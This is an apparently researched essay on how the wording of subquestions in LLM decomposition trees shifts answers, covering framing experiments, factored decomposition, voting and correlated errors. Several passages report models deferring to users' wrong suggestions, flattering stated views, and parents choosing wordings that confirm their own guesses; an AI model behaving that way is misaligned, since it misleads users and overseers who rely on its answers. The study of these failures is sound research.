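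Whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear more or less sensitive to framing than people also depends on which human experiment they are compared with. The 50-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment is larger than either model's no-card gap.

Most of the cards' content counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option most of the time under gain wording, so extra reasons to choose it would mainly affect the loss-worded versions and narrow the gap, although GPT-4o-mini's gap grew. The smaller gaps with cards therefore don't show that information makes a model resistant to framing.

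Plain paraphrases also changed the strength of the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Across the three versions, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The students saw only the original wording, so we don't know whether their gap would have varied as much.

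None of these models reasoned before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and found that reasoning made a big difference. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed their choices between gambles when the two options swapped places, whereas conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat often did. People were much closer to the reasoning models. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference between the two kinds of model.

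Ge and colleagues report the same pattern for gains and losses, but this result is much harder to interpret because the gain and loss versions describe different outcomes. In one choice, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $3,500, while the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. By contrast, saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome.

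The measure also expects people to reverse their choice. If *g* is the share who take the gamble when it involves gains and *l* the share who take it when it involves losses, then

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*g* − (1 − *l*)|.

Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble for gains, since it is worth $4,000 on average, and the certain option for losses. They get a perfect score of 1. But people often take the certain gain and gamble to avoid the certain loss. If 20% gamble for gains and 90% for losses, the score is still 0.9. A model that always chooses the certain option scores 0, although it has been cautious both times.

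People can therefore score well on this measure while showing the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman used to explain framing effects, so the result doesn't show that people resist framing better than conversational models. The result for option order is more convincing, because swapping the options doesn't change the decision.

### What makes people and models hard to compare?

When different people answer two wordings of a subquestion, their answers may differ because the people do, whereas the same model can answer both. Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to one wording and 50% to the other. If a researcher asks one person each wording, their answers will differ half the time. But two people who both get the first wording will also disagree 48% of the time, so almost all of the disagreement comes from asking different people. If a model always answered yes to one wording and no to the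 other, the difference would come entirely from the wording.

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers asked GPT-3.5 about its politics, and it chose "strongly conservative", the last option, in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3% of 1,030 runs. No realistic sample of people would agree so completely and then switch to the opposite answer because the options were reordered.

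Comparing averages doesn't solve the problem. A model's answers can flip in opposite directions and cancel out in its average, and a human experiment with one question and hundreds of people can't show how many individuals would have changed their minds.

A model's answer to a single version of a question can also be a poor basis for comparing it with people. Oh and Demberg found that new option labels could reverse a model's apparent moral preferences, and they conclude that earlier claims about how well models match people's moral judgments don't hold up.

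Researchers could learn more about individuals by asking each person both versions, but people remember their earlier answers. Someone who notices that two questions are equivalent may deliberately give matching answers, and so appear less affected by wording than a person who sees only one version. Webson and colleagues dealt with this by giving each person only one test item, before any control items. Models don't carry over earlier answers in this way, because each question is asked in a new conversation.

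In a small pilot, students answered 32 items in a row, and some gradually reinterpreted the instruction. One student, asked whether sentences were grammatical, began to suspect that "grammatical" was also meant to cover whether a sentence was true, because almost all the sentences were grammatical. A model answering a subquestion in a decomposition tree can't adjust in this way, because it gets only one question. The fairest human comparison is therefore a person who also gets only one question.

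Another problem is that models have probably been trained on accounts of famous experiments, including how people responded. To test whether this matters, Bose either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook disease problem or an invented one with the same structure. The table shows how much more often gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option when the wording described gains rather than losses. For people, the difference is about 50 points.

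| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

Without the name, the model almost always chose the certain option, so framing could do little to change its answers. This can't fully explain the small gap. When the prompt also told the model that it was sceptical and independent-minded, it chose the certain option only about half the time, but the gap on the textbook problem was still just 4 points. On the invented scenario, the gap was 14 points in the opposite direction.

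The effect was larger in the invented scenario, so the model wasn't simply repeating the textbook percentages. Naming the experiment may have worked like an instruction to act as a typical participant. Bose found something similar with conformity, the tendency to go along with a group that is obviously wrong. In the classic experiment, about 37% of people's answers conform. The same model never conformed in the routine version of the textbook task, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly changed.

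Bose told the model which experiment it was in, so these results don't show how often a model recognises an experiment without being told. The framing result also comes from a single model and one scenario of each kind. Chandramouli and Gernand's models showed large framing effects without that label, so it isn't always necessary for such effects.

There are still signs that familiarity may have affected the models' answers. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards to read, almost all of their remaining gap came from the version closest to Tversky and Kahneman's problem, in which an outbreak kills 400 people for certain. The models may have been repeating a familiar pattern, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. Recognizing the problem could also hide a framing effect, if a model remembers that the two wordings are equivalent. Subquestions in a real tree are rarely famous, so results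 on famous problems could overstate or understate how much rewording them changes a model's answers.

### Which rewordings move people less?

The answer depends on the type of rewording, and the evidence is much better for some types than for others.

| Rewording | Do people move less than models? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite yes/no questions | Yes, compared with the older chat models. Some newer models seem about as steady as people. | Fairly good, since people and models answered the same dilemmas |
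| Order of the options | Yes, compared with conversational models. Reasoning models are about as steady as people. | Moderate, from choices between gambles |
| Gain–loss framing | Probably, compared with models that answer immediately and have little information. Otherwise it varies. | Mixed, because the human tests differed from the models' |
| Leading wording and suggested numbers | Not in general. A model that knows the answer can be steadier than people, and one that doesn't can be much less steady. | Weak, with few direct comparisons |
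| Plain paraphrases and typos | Probably, but researchers have mostly assumed this. | Very weak, since these studies had no human participants |

The claim that models are more sensitive to wording than people is therefore too broad. The evidence for it is strongest for models that answer yes/no or multiple-choice questions without reasoning. For the plain paraphrases that a parent is most likely to produce by accident, we have many measurements of models but almost none of people.

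Replacing people with models may also make wording effects harder to detect, whatever their size. If a tree gives an ambiguous subquestion to several people, they will tend to interpret it differently, and the parent can tell from their disagreement that something is wrong. Copies of one model may all interpret it the same way, so the parent sees agreement that comes only from the wording it chose.

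## What happens when the parent model writes the question?

When a model writes the subquestions, it also determines which misleading cues reach its children. Suppose a user asks whether the creatine trial supports the claim about memory and adds, "I'm fairly sure the sample was large enough." If the parent sends a child only the trial report and the question "Was the sample large enough?", the child's prompt doesn't include the user's opinion. But the parent's prompt does, and the parent may instead write, "Given the adequate sample, how strong is the result?" Nothing in the child's prompt then shows that the assumption was the user's guess.

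### How much does a separate context help?

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2023, tested how well separate contexts keep such cues out. The researchers gave a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 a total of 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways:

- In chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step and then answered.
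- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them, all in one context that included the root question.
- In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, then combined the replies. This is the only one of the three methods that works like a decomposition tree.

The researchers then added one of two misleading cues. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer but asked what the model thought. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A", and the researchers scored only questions for which "A" was wrong.

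| Method | Accuracy with no cue | Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | Change when every example's answer is "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | −16.6 points | −7.1 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −21.3 points | −1.2 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −29.1 points | −2.8 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | −9.2 points | +2.1 points |

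Separate contexts seem to have made the model less likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, since splitting the question within a single context made it more likely to do so. Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about 4 points when there was no cue. With the wrong suggestion, its accuracy was roughly 73%, compared with 65% for chain of thought. The other cue had little effect on any method that involved reasoning, and the researchers attributed the 2-point gain to noise.

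The researchers searched samples of the model's reasoning for mentions of the cues and found none. But a subquestion can favour the suggested answer without mentioning the user, for example by asking only for evidence that supports it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate contexts to help only if the subquestions don't contain the cue, but they didn't measure how often subquestions contained it.

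The remaining loss of 9 points could come from slanted subquestions or from the last step, when the model receives the root question again and may ignore replies that don't fit the suggestion. A researcher could separate these two causes by removing the suggestion from the last step only. Any loss that persisted would have to come from the subquestions.

Another of their tests suggests that parents try to pass such cues on. Users described themselves and their views before asking a question about philosophy, politics or language-processing research. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user about half the time. With factored decomposition, the model disagreed 14.7% of the time, compared with about 5% for the other two reasoning methods. The researchers don't count this as a success, because the model openly reasoned about what the user would want. They think factored decomposition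 reduced the flattery mainly because the model failed to write subquestions whose answers would reveal the user's views.

### How does a cue get into a subquestion?

A parent has to give its children enough context, and that context can contain a cue. The prompt in the 2023 study told the parent that each subquestion would go to someone who couldn't see the original problem, so it should quote any relevant passage in full. Quoting the passage helps the child understand the question, but it also passes on any slant in the passage.

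A parent can also bring back an assumption that an earlier answer contradicted. One root question in the study was "When should you watch out for vampires?", and the correct option was that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. One subquestion was whether vampires exist according to folklore, and the child answered no. Other children answered that vampires are active at night and that the moon affects them. The parent then combined all three answers in a last subquestion: when should you watch out for vampires, given that they don't exist, are active at night and respond to the moon? The child answered "During a new moon", and the model finally chose "in dark places".

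Turning a claim into a question can create a presupposition even when nobody has expressed an opinion. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" The question presupposes that a Bollywood movie won, which is what the fact-checker needs to find out. It also presupposes that there were Oscars in 1928, but the first ceremony was in 1929.

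Their solution is to have a model rewrite each question before anyone uses it. Here, the rewritten questions are whether there was an Oscar in 1928; if so, whether a Bollywood movie won it; and if one did, which movie it was.

Developers may be teaching models to write questions that presuppose parts of a claim. The prompt that Roy Dipta and Ferraro used to generate questions includes a claim that a parkway opened after almost two decades of community requests. One of the example questions for this claim is "How many years of community requests preceded the opening of the parkway?" A parent that copies this pattern will treat parts of the claim as settled. Other examples in the same prompt avoid the problem by asking whether something happened.

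Rewriting can also make questions unsuitable for a tree. For a claim about how a drug affects the kidneys, the rewriting step turned three questions into 12. One of these was "If yes, what is reflected in them?", which makes no sense on its own. The list also included some of the original questions with their presuppositions intact. A model that sees the whole list can probably handle these problems, but a child that receives only one of the questions can't.

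### Did removing presuppositions make the verdicts steadier?

Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tested whether their questions made a fact-checking model less sensitive to its instructions. The model had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. It did this with no subquestions, with ordinary subquestions, and with subquestions rewritten to remove presuppositions.

They repeated each test with three versions of the model's instructions, two of which had nearly the same content with the sections in a different order. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst instructions for one model, QwQ-32B. The accuracy figures give equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.

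| Claims | No subquestions | Ordinary subquestions | Presuppositions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (the full BioNLI set) | 5.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Wikipedia (WICE) | 7.3 points | 3.5 points | 5.8 points |

Ordinary decomposition therefore accounted for most of the reduction in spread, and removing presuppositions undid some of it. The results for other models were similar. Ordinary subquestions gave the smallest spread in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

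Removing presuppositions raised accuracy on the biomedical claims by between 0.4 and 2.6 points compared with ordinary subquestions, averaged over the three sets of instructions. On the Wikipedia claims, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for one model and 0.5 for the other.

This study is only indirect evidence about trees. The researchers varied the fact-checker's instructions but never the wording of a given subquestion, so the spread doesn't show how much a presupposing question changes its own answer. The fact-checker was also given the claim, the evidence and all the questions together, so it could detect when a question assumed too much. That is much harder for a child model given only the question.

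In one variant, which is closer to how a decomposition tree works, a model answered the subquestions and the fact-checker then received those answers. This lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suggest that mistakes in the intermediate answers carried through to the verdict.

### Should a parent choose questions by the answers they get?

A parent can write several versions of a subquestion and keep the one that works best with its child. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Text Modular Networks* to train a parent whose two children were a calculator and a model that finds short answers in a passage.

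One of their root questions asks how many years the services sector took to rebound. The passage reports a decline in 2002 and a rebound in 2003, and the training data gives the final answer as 1. The system looks for two numbers in the passage that differ by 1, and so works out that the children should answer "2003" and "2002". For each of these steps, another model writes several possible subquestions. In the notation used earlier, the system keeps every subquestion *q* for which

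*F*(*q*) overlaps with the expected answer.

The parent then learns from the remaining subquestions. One of them was "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" The root question doesn't mention a dip, so the parent was learning to use whatever phrasing worked for this particular child model.

After training, the parent has no expected answer to compare with, so it tries several subquestions at each step and searches for the best sequence. The scoring penalises new words and uses a classifier trained to recognise sequences that led to correct answers. When Khot and colleagues removed the search and took the parent's most likely subquestion each time, the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, fell from 62 to 42. They explain that the child often couldn't answer that subquestion, while a different decomposition might have worked. This shows that the choice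 of question matters a great deal in a working tree, although the alternatives differed in content as well as wording.

Selecting subquestions by their answers is fairly safe when the final answer is known, but not when the parent only has a guess. Suppose the parent thinks the creatine trial's sample was large enough. It tries five wordings and keeps any that gets a "yes". Suppose also that the child is right 80% of the time, independently for each wording. If the correct answer is no, the chance of getting at least one "yes" is

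1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If the correct answer is yes, a parent that selects among wordings has an almost 100% chance of getting a "yes". With a single wording, a "yes" would be four times as likely when the sample was large enough as when it wasn't (80% against 20%). After the selection, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. The answer is much weaker evidence because the parent usually gets the "yes" it expected even when the sample was too small.

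Khot and colleagues recognised a related difficulty with yes/no questions, which their system didn't handle. A huge number of irrelevant questions have the expected yes or no answer, so a matching answer doesn't show that the parent asked the right question.

Another option is to prefer questions that the child answers confidently. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, trained a small model to decide when a fact-checking system should split a claim further. They had no correct answers for the newly created subclaims, so they rewarded increases in the fact-checker's confidence:

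confidence = |probability of "true" − probability of "false"|.

Confidence usually rose with accuracy (correlation 0.88). On claims from the search engine Perplexity that contained two or four facts, the trained system was on average 12 points more accurate than existing methods. But on ChatGPT claims with four facts each, when the fact-checker could look up evidence, the trained system was less accurate than a standard splitting prompt (65% versus 84%) even though confidence was slightly higher (0.64 versus 0.62). Lu and colleagues attribute such failures to a fact-checker that was too weak for the harder claims. A parent trained in this way could learn to ask questions that lead a weak child to give wrong answers with high confidence.

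Developers now train parents on much harder tasks, but they still rely on known answers. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of web research by a lead model and its subagents, keeping only the records that ended in a correct answer. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes other systems that train the parent alone or together with its subagents. Known answers prevent the parent from simply confirming its guesses. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, training will still reward a slanted subquestion that happens to lead to a correct answer.

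### How does splitting a claim change the verdict?

Many more measurements come from studies of fact-checking systems, which often split a text into small claims and check each one separately. Most of these studies compare whole splitting methods, which differ in the number of subclaims and the information in each as well as in wording. Their results are therefore a loose upper limit on the effect of wording alone.

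In one test, Lu and colleagues ran the same fact-checker, Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence, on the same Perplexity claims split by five different methods, and its accuracy ranged from 24% to 80%. The system accepts a claim only if it accepts every subclaim, so a method that produces more subclaims gives it more chances to reject a true claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) had already found that FActScore, a measure of how much of a text is factually supported, depends on the method of splitting.

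*DnDScore* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. It compares bare subclaims with versions that include more context, such as a name in place of a pronoun. The extra context changed 19% of the verdicts, mostly from false to true, so missing context probably caused many of the original rejections. But the added background may also have made some claims easier to accept, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily all better.

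A parent can also drop qualifications. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that generic methods often split claims too finely and weaken details about how certain a claim is and who made it. For example, "The researchers report that creatine may improve memory" might become "Creatine improves memory". A child would be correct to reject the second version, but its answer wouldn't help the parent judge the first.

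Fixed templates cause a similar problem. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that forcing a short claim into a set list of questions, such as who, what and when, produces vague fragments. Splitting a claim into only as many facts as it contains avoids this. Splitting too little causes a different problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) finds that a fact-checker may accept a compound claim after finding evidence for only part of it.

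The best evidence that bad wording often does little harm comes from *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions. The researchers examined how a model had split 120 passages and found problems in 11 of them. Five of these slightly changed the meaning. When the researchers corrected the faulty subclaims by hand and ran the check again, the scores of the affected passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

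This is one of the few experiments that changed only the wording of the child models' questions in a working system. The result is reassuring about the mistakes a competent model makes when it splits a text, but it doesn't show how much the scores would have varied if the model had chosen other, equally acceptable wordings for the remaining 109 passages.

### What do lead agents tell their subagents?

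In current agent systems, the parent often writes a long set of instructions instead of a single question. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the connection between the parent and the subagent is just a prompt, so specifying the task correctly depends on how well the parent writes.

Developers mostly respond by instructing parent models to include more context. In Lan and colleagues' system, the parent's prompt must include why the task matters, what the parent has established, what is uncertain and what it has ruled out. They found that without this context, subagents tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the parent had already confirmed. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, likewise instructs parents to include their reasons and enough background for the prompt to be understood on its own.

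Some evidence suggests that this helps. On 200 difficult web-research questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% when it worked alone, 50.0% when it could delegate but had no guidance on how, and 57.7% with Lan and colleagues' full instructions. Those instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more and required subagents to cite their sources, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better briefing.

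What the parent has "established" may also be wrong, and models often answer as if a false premise were true. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, show how a parent's mistaken assumptions can lead a child to search for the wrong thing. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, look up facts such as the publication years of books and countries' economic growth. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, a parent with no search tool was either required or allowed to delegate each item to a copy of the same model. The researchers compared facts from before the models' training cutoff with more recent ones, which couldn't have been in the parent's training data.

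| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Parent must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Parent may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

Delegation did much more harm when the parent lacked the relevant knowledge. One reason was that parents added details to the questions, and these details were often wrong when the question was about recent facts. For example, a parent that had to find the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club* asked its child for "the most notable film or short film" with that title.

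The parent may have had to guess what kind of works the titles were. The prompt quoted from the book test asks for the "release year" of "each of the following" and then lists titles, and people more often speak of films as having a release year. But a single agent that made the same guess would see search results about a novel and could correct itself. Here, the child had instructions to look for a film, and the parent saw only the child's final answer.

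Wording explains only part of the drop. Some parents bundled several items into one question, and some got no indication that a child had failed to open a website, so they kept sending it back to the same site. One parent rejected a correct publication year because its own recall of the book was wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues also note that single agents sometimes add unsupported details to their searches. Still, the comparison between older and recent facts suggests that a parent's additions are most dangerous on the subjects where its own knowledge is weakest, which are also the subjects where it most needs a child's answer.

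A parent model's unstated assumptions can shape the questions it writes. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models investigate invented cases by searching a small collection of documents. In some runs, the user proposed a wrong answer at the start. The models wrote their own search queries, so, like a parent, they had to decide what to ask.

When GPT-5.6 Luna started with the wrong answer, its searches were 55.5 percentage points less likely to find any evidence against that answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was 41 points less likely to find such evidence, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were almost unaffected on both measures. Three other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, found the contrary evidence as often as before but still lost 15 to 22 points of accuracy, so the loss came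 from what they did after the search.

The search tool in this experiment only matched keywords, so a query that repeated the name in the user's suggestion would bring up documents about that name, whether or not the model was looking for support. A child model might be more helpful because it could mention contrary evidence without being asked. But it would need access to that evidence, which often depends on what the parent sends.

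Models also tend to choose tests that they expect to confirm their theory. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted. The models often proposed sequences that their current theory predicted would fit. Instructions to counter this habit raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. In a tree, a parent with the same habit could word every subquestion neutrally and still get a one-sided set of answers, because it never asks the questions whose answers could count against its theory.

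Isolation is now partly a design choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start either an ordinary subagent that sees only its instructions or a "fork" that inherits the whole conversation, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a fork were asked about the creatine sample, its context would include the purpose of the question but also the user's opinion.

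## How would wording effects add up across a tree, and how could they be measured?

A small wording effect at each node could change the root answer most of the time or almost never, depending on how each parent combines its children's answers and whether errors in different answers tend to occur together. Researchers have rarely reworded a node in a working tree and recorded the effect on the root answer, so the calculations below are only illustrative.

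### From one node to the root

Suppose the root answer is yes only when every child says yes, as when a parent accepts a trial only if it passes every check. Suppose also that rewording flips each child's answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* answers changes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 34% for 4 children and 81% for 16.

A change in a child's answer doesn't always reach the root. If all four children's original answers were yes, any flip turns the root answer to no, so the root changes 34% of the time. If one original answer was no, the root changes only when that child flips and the other three don't, which happens 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). If two were no, the root changes less than 1% of the time. Under this rule, a yes at the root is more likely to change than a no.

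A different rule can keep nearly all the flips from changing the root. It splits the 16 children into four groups of four and passes a group if any of its answers is yes. If all 16 answers were originally yes, a group fails only when all four of its answers flip, so the root changes about 0.04% of the time instead of 81%. But if only one answer in each group was yes, there is much less redundancy, and the root changes 26% of the time.

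Most parents weigh their children's answers less mechanically. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that a child says yes under two wordings. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the root answer is yes when this child says yes, and *r*₀ the chance when it says no. Then

shift at the root = (*p* − *q*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

If rewording lowers the child's chance of answering yes from 90% to 70%, and the root answers yes 80% of the time after a yes from the child and 30% after a no, the root's chance of answering yes falls by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. This assumes that the parent receives only "yes" or "no". If the child also sends an explanation, or the parent keeps the subquestion in its text, the wording can affect the root in other ways.

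There is some evidence of both damping and amplification, but none from trees. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers suppressed a single word of the prompt inside a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, as it solved grade-school math problems. The reasoning changed substantively in 29% of responses and the final answer in 23%, so at least a fifth of the substantive changes in reasoning left the answer unchanged.

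*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found the opposite pattern in AI agents that analyse datasets. Perturbing the agents changed their final conclusions more than it changed their choice of variables or statistical model. The researchers attribute this to conclusions requiring the most subjective judgment, which amplifies small differences from earlier steps. A parent that has to decide whether a body of evidence is "strong" makes a similarly subjective judgment, so it could amplify differences in the answers it receives.

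Small shifts can also build up when a parent adds its children's answers. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models answered a 62-item political questionnaire in its official wording and in a paraphrase. The two sets of answers matched closely item by item, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.97. But in English, four models' total economic scores rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points with the paraphrase. Random shifts would mostly have cancelled over so many items, so either the models or the paraphrases were biased in one direction.

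### Would asking in several wordings help?

A parent could protect itself by asking one subquestion in five wordings and taking the majority answer. Suppose the child gets each wording wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five answers are:

10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If one parent writes all five wordings with the same slant, the child may get all five right or all five wrong together. A majority vote is then wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single answer. If the errors are independent half the time and shared by all five answers the other half, the vote is wrong about 5% of the time.

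Voting can also make errors more likely. If a subquestion's slant makes the child wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over five of its answers is wrong 68% of the time, and the parent then receives a wrong answer with majority support.

### How often do answers share an error?

The best case for independence comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes more than a million moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1-mini chose each move, and the system kept asking until one answer led by three votes. If the right answer has probability *p*, competes with a single wrong answer, and needs a lead of *k* votes, it wins with probability

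1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, that is 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues also ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors.

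Every vote on a step used the same prompt, so this is evidence about resampling noise, not wording. The prompt also included the strategy, which left the model almost nothing to interpret. The researchers suggest paraphrasing the prompt when a step keeps failing, but they didn't test this.

In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, Tarasov and Shridhar (2024) had GPT-3.5 split each of about 7,400 grade-school mathematics problems into subquestions three separate times. The model then answered each set of subquestions and gave a final answer for each. A single set led to the right answer 69% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from that figure.

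| Sets that led to the right answer | Share of problems | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 3% |
| One | 12% | 20% |
| Two | 15% | 44% |
| All three | 55% | 33% |

At least two of the three sets were right on 70% of the problems, barely better than the 69% for a single set. If the sets' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 77%, so voting captured only about 15% of the gain expected from independent errors.

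Much of this clustering must come from difficulty, since the model fails some problems however it splits them. The sets also differed in content as well as wording, and the model answered all the subquestions in a set together, with the original problem in view, unlike an isolated child. The comparison therefore can't show how much a shared slant contributes. But the cause hardly matters when deciding whether a parent should vote, because voting can't correct either kind of shared error.

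GPT-3.5 also could not easily identify bad sets of subquestions. When it rated its own subquestions for usefulness, the final answer was right 72% of the time if it flagged none of them and 62% of the time if it flagged at least one.

Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. Weaker models' votes explain part of that gap, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share errors, especially accurate models and models from the same developer.

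### Can isolated workers move together?

Giving each worker a separate context stops workers from copying each other, but their errors still aren't independent if they all read the same slanted question. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting game in which anyone who picks A survives, but those who pick B survive only if enough others do too. One version begins by saying that you will survive if you choose A. The other says that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times, always in a new session.

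The models chose B 4.3% of the time with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. Taking the majority of several answers would widen this gap. If a parent took five answers at random from these results, B would win a majority less than 0.1% of the time with the first wording and 82% with the second.

This is probably close to a worst case. The game has no correct answer to constrain the models' choices. The versions also differ in content as well as emphasis, since only the first says that every living human must choose, and only the first says what happens if exactly half pick B. The effect of wording also varied widely across model families. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%.

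Responses with visible reasoning showed a smaller gap, from 0.3% to 25%, compared with 5% to 81% for the rest. The comparison was exploratory, and the use of different models may explain some of the difference. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation amplifies framing effects, but they had no comparison group of models that communicated.

### Comparing a tree with merged versions of itself

Researchers can also look for shared errors by asking the same question through trees of different shapes. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) starts from a chain of three questions: when did World War II end, who was president then, and who was the president's wife? Merging all three gives "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" Researchers can also merge only the first two or only the last two. A tree of *n* questions has *n* − 1 links, and merging can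 remove any of them, so the tree has 2ⁿ⁻¹ versions, including the original.

A model is operadically consistent on a tree if every version of the tree leads to the same final answer. An operad is a mathematical structure for operations that take several inputs, give one output and plug into one another. Llama 3 8B failed this test on the First Lady chain. Three of the four versions gave the correct answer, Bess Truman, but the fully merged question gave Eleanor Roosevelt.

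*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) tested 12 models without extended reasoning on four sets of questions. It compared each model's direct answer to a question with the answer the model reached through a ready-made two-step split. Models whose two answers matched more often were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 on the four sets.

Some of that correlation is automatic. Two right answers always agree, so if a model is right 90% of the time by each route, its two answers must agree at least 80% of the time. Comparison with resampling is more informative. When the researchers instead sampled ten step-by-step answers to the original question, agreement among them tracked accuracy about as well on two of the sets, but the correlation fell to about 0.45 on the other two. Resampling the second step of the split ten times didn't reproduce the result either.

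A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer consistently and still contradict it when the question is asked in another form. Resampling was the better single predictor for five reasoning models, but agreement between the two routes added information for those models too. This suggests a parent would catch more errors by changing the structure of a question than by repeating it.

When the direct and decomposed answers disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, and sometimes a subquestion is at fault. For example, when asked directly which mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to, the model correctly answered Greek mythology. In the decomposed version, the first subquestion was about the city, which the model correctly gave as Sicyon. The second was "What is Sicyon a part of?" The model replied "Corinthia", a sensible answer because the subquestion omitted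 the word "mythology".

These results are about restructuring a question, which changes it much more than paraphrasing does. They suggest, together with Tarasov and Shridhar's counts and Kim and colleagues' finding that errors on slanted questions cluster in particular cases, that real errors lie between the two extremes in the voting example. When one parent writes all five wordings, the vote's error rate is probably closer to 10% than to 0.9%.

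### An experiment on a fixed tree

To test wording effects directly, a researcher could run a tree once, save every question, document and answer, and then reword one subquestion while keeping everything else the same. The most realistic rewordings are the ones the parent produces when rerun on the same root question. The researcher could also test a deliberately leading version.

People should check each pair of wordings without knowing which is the original or how any model answered. They need the child's documents to catch changes of meaning, such as the replacement of "analyse" with "recruit" in the creatine example. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) offers a workable procedure, in which two people separately judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning and whether it sounds natural. Out of 100 sentences in each language, one judge objected and the other did not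 for 0 in English, 11 in Russian and 23 in Serbian.

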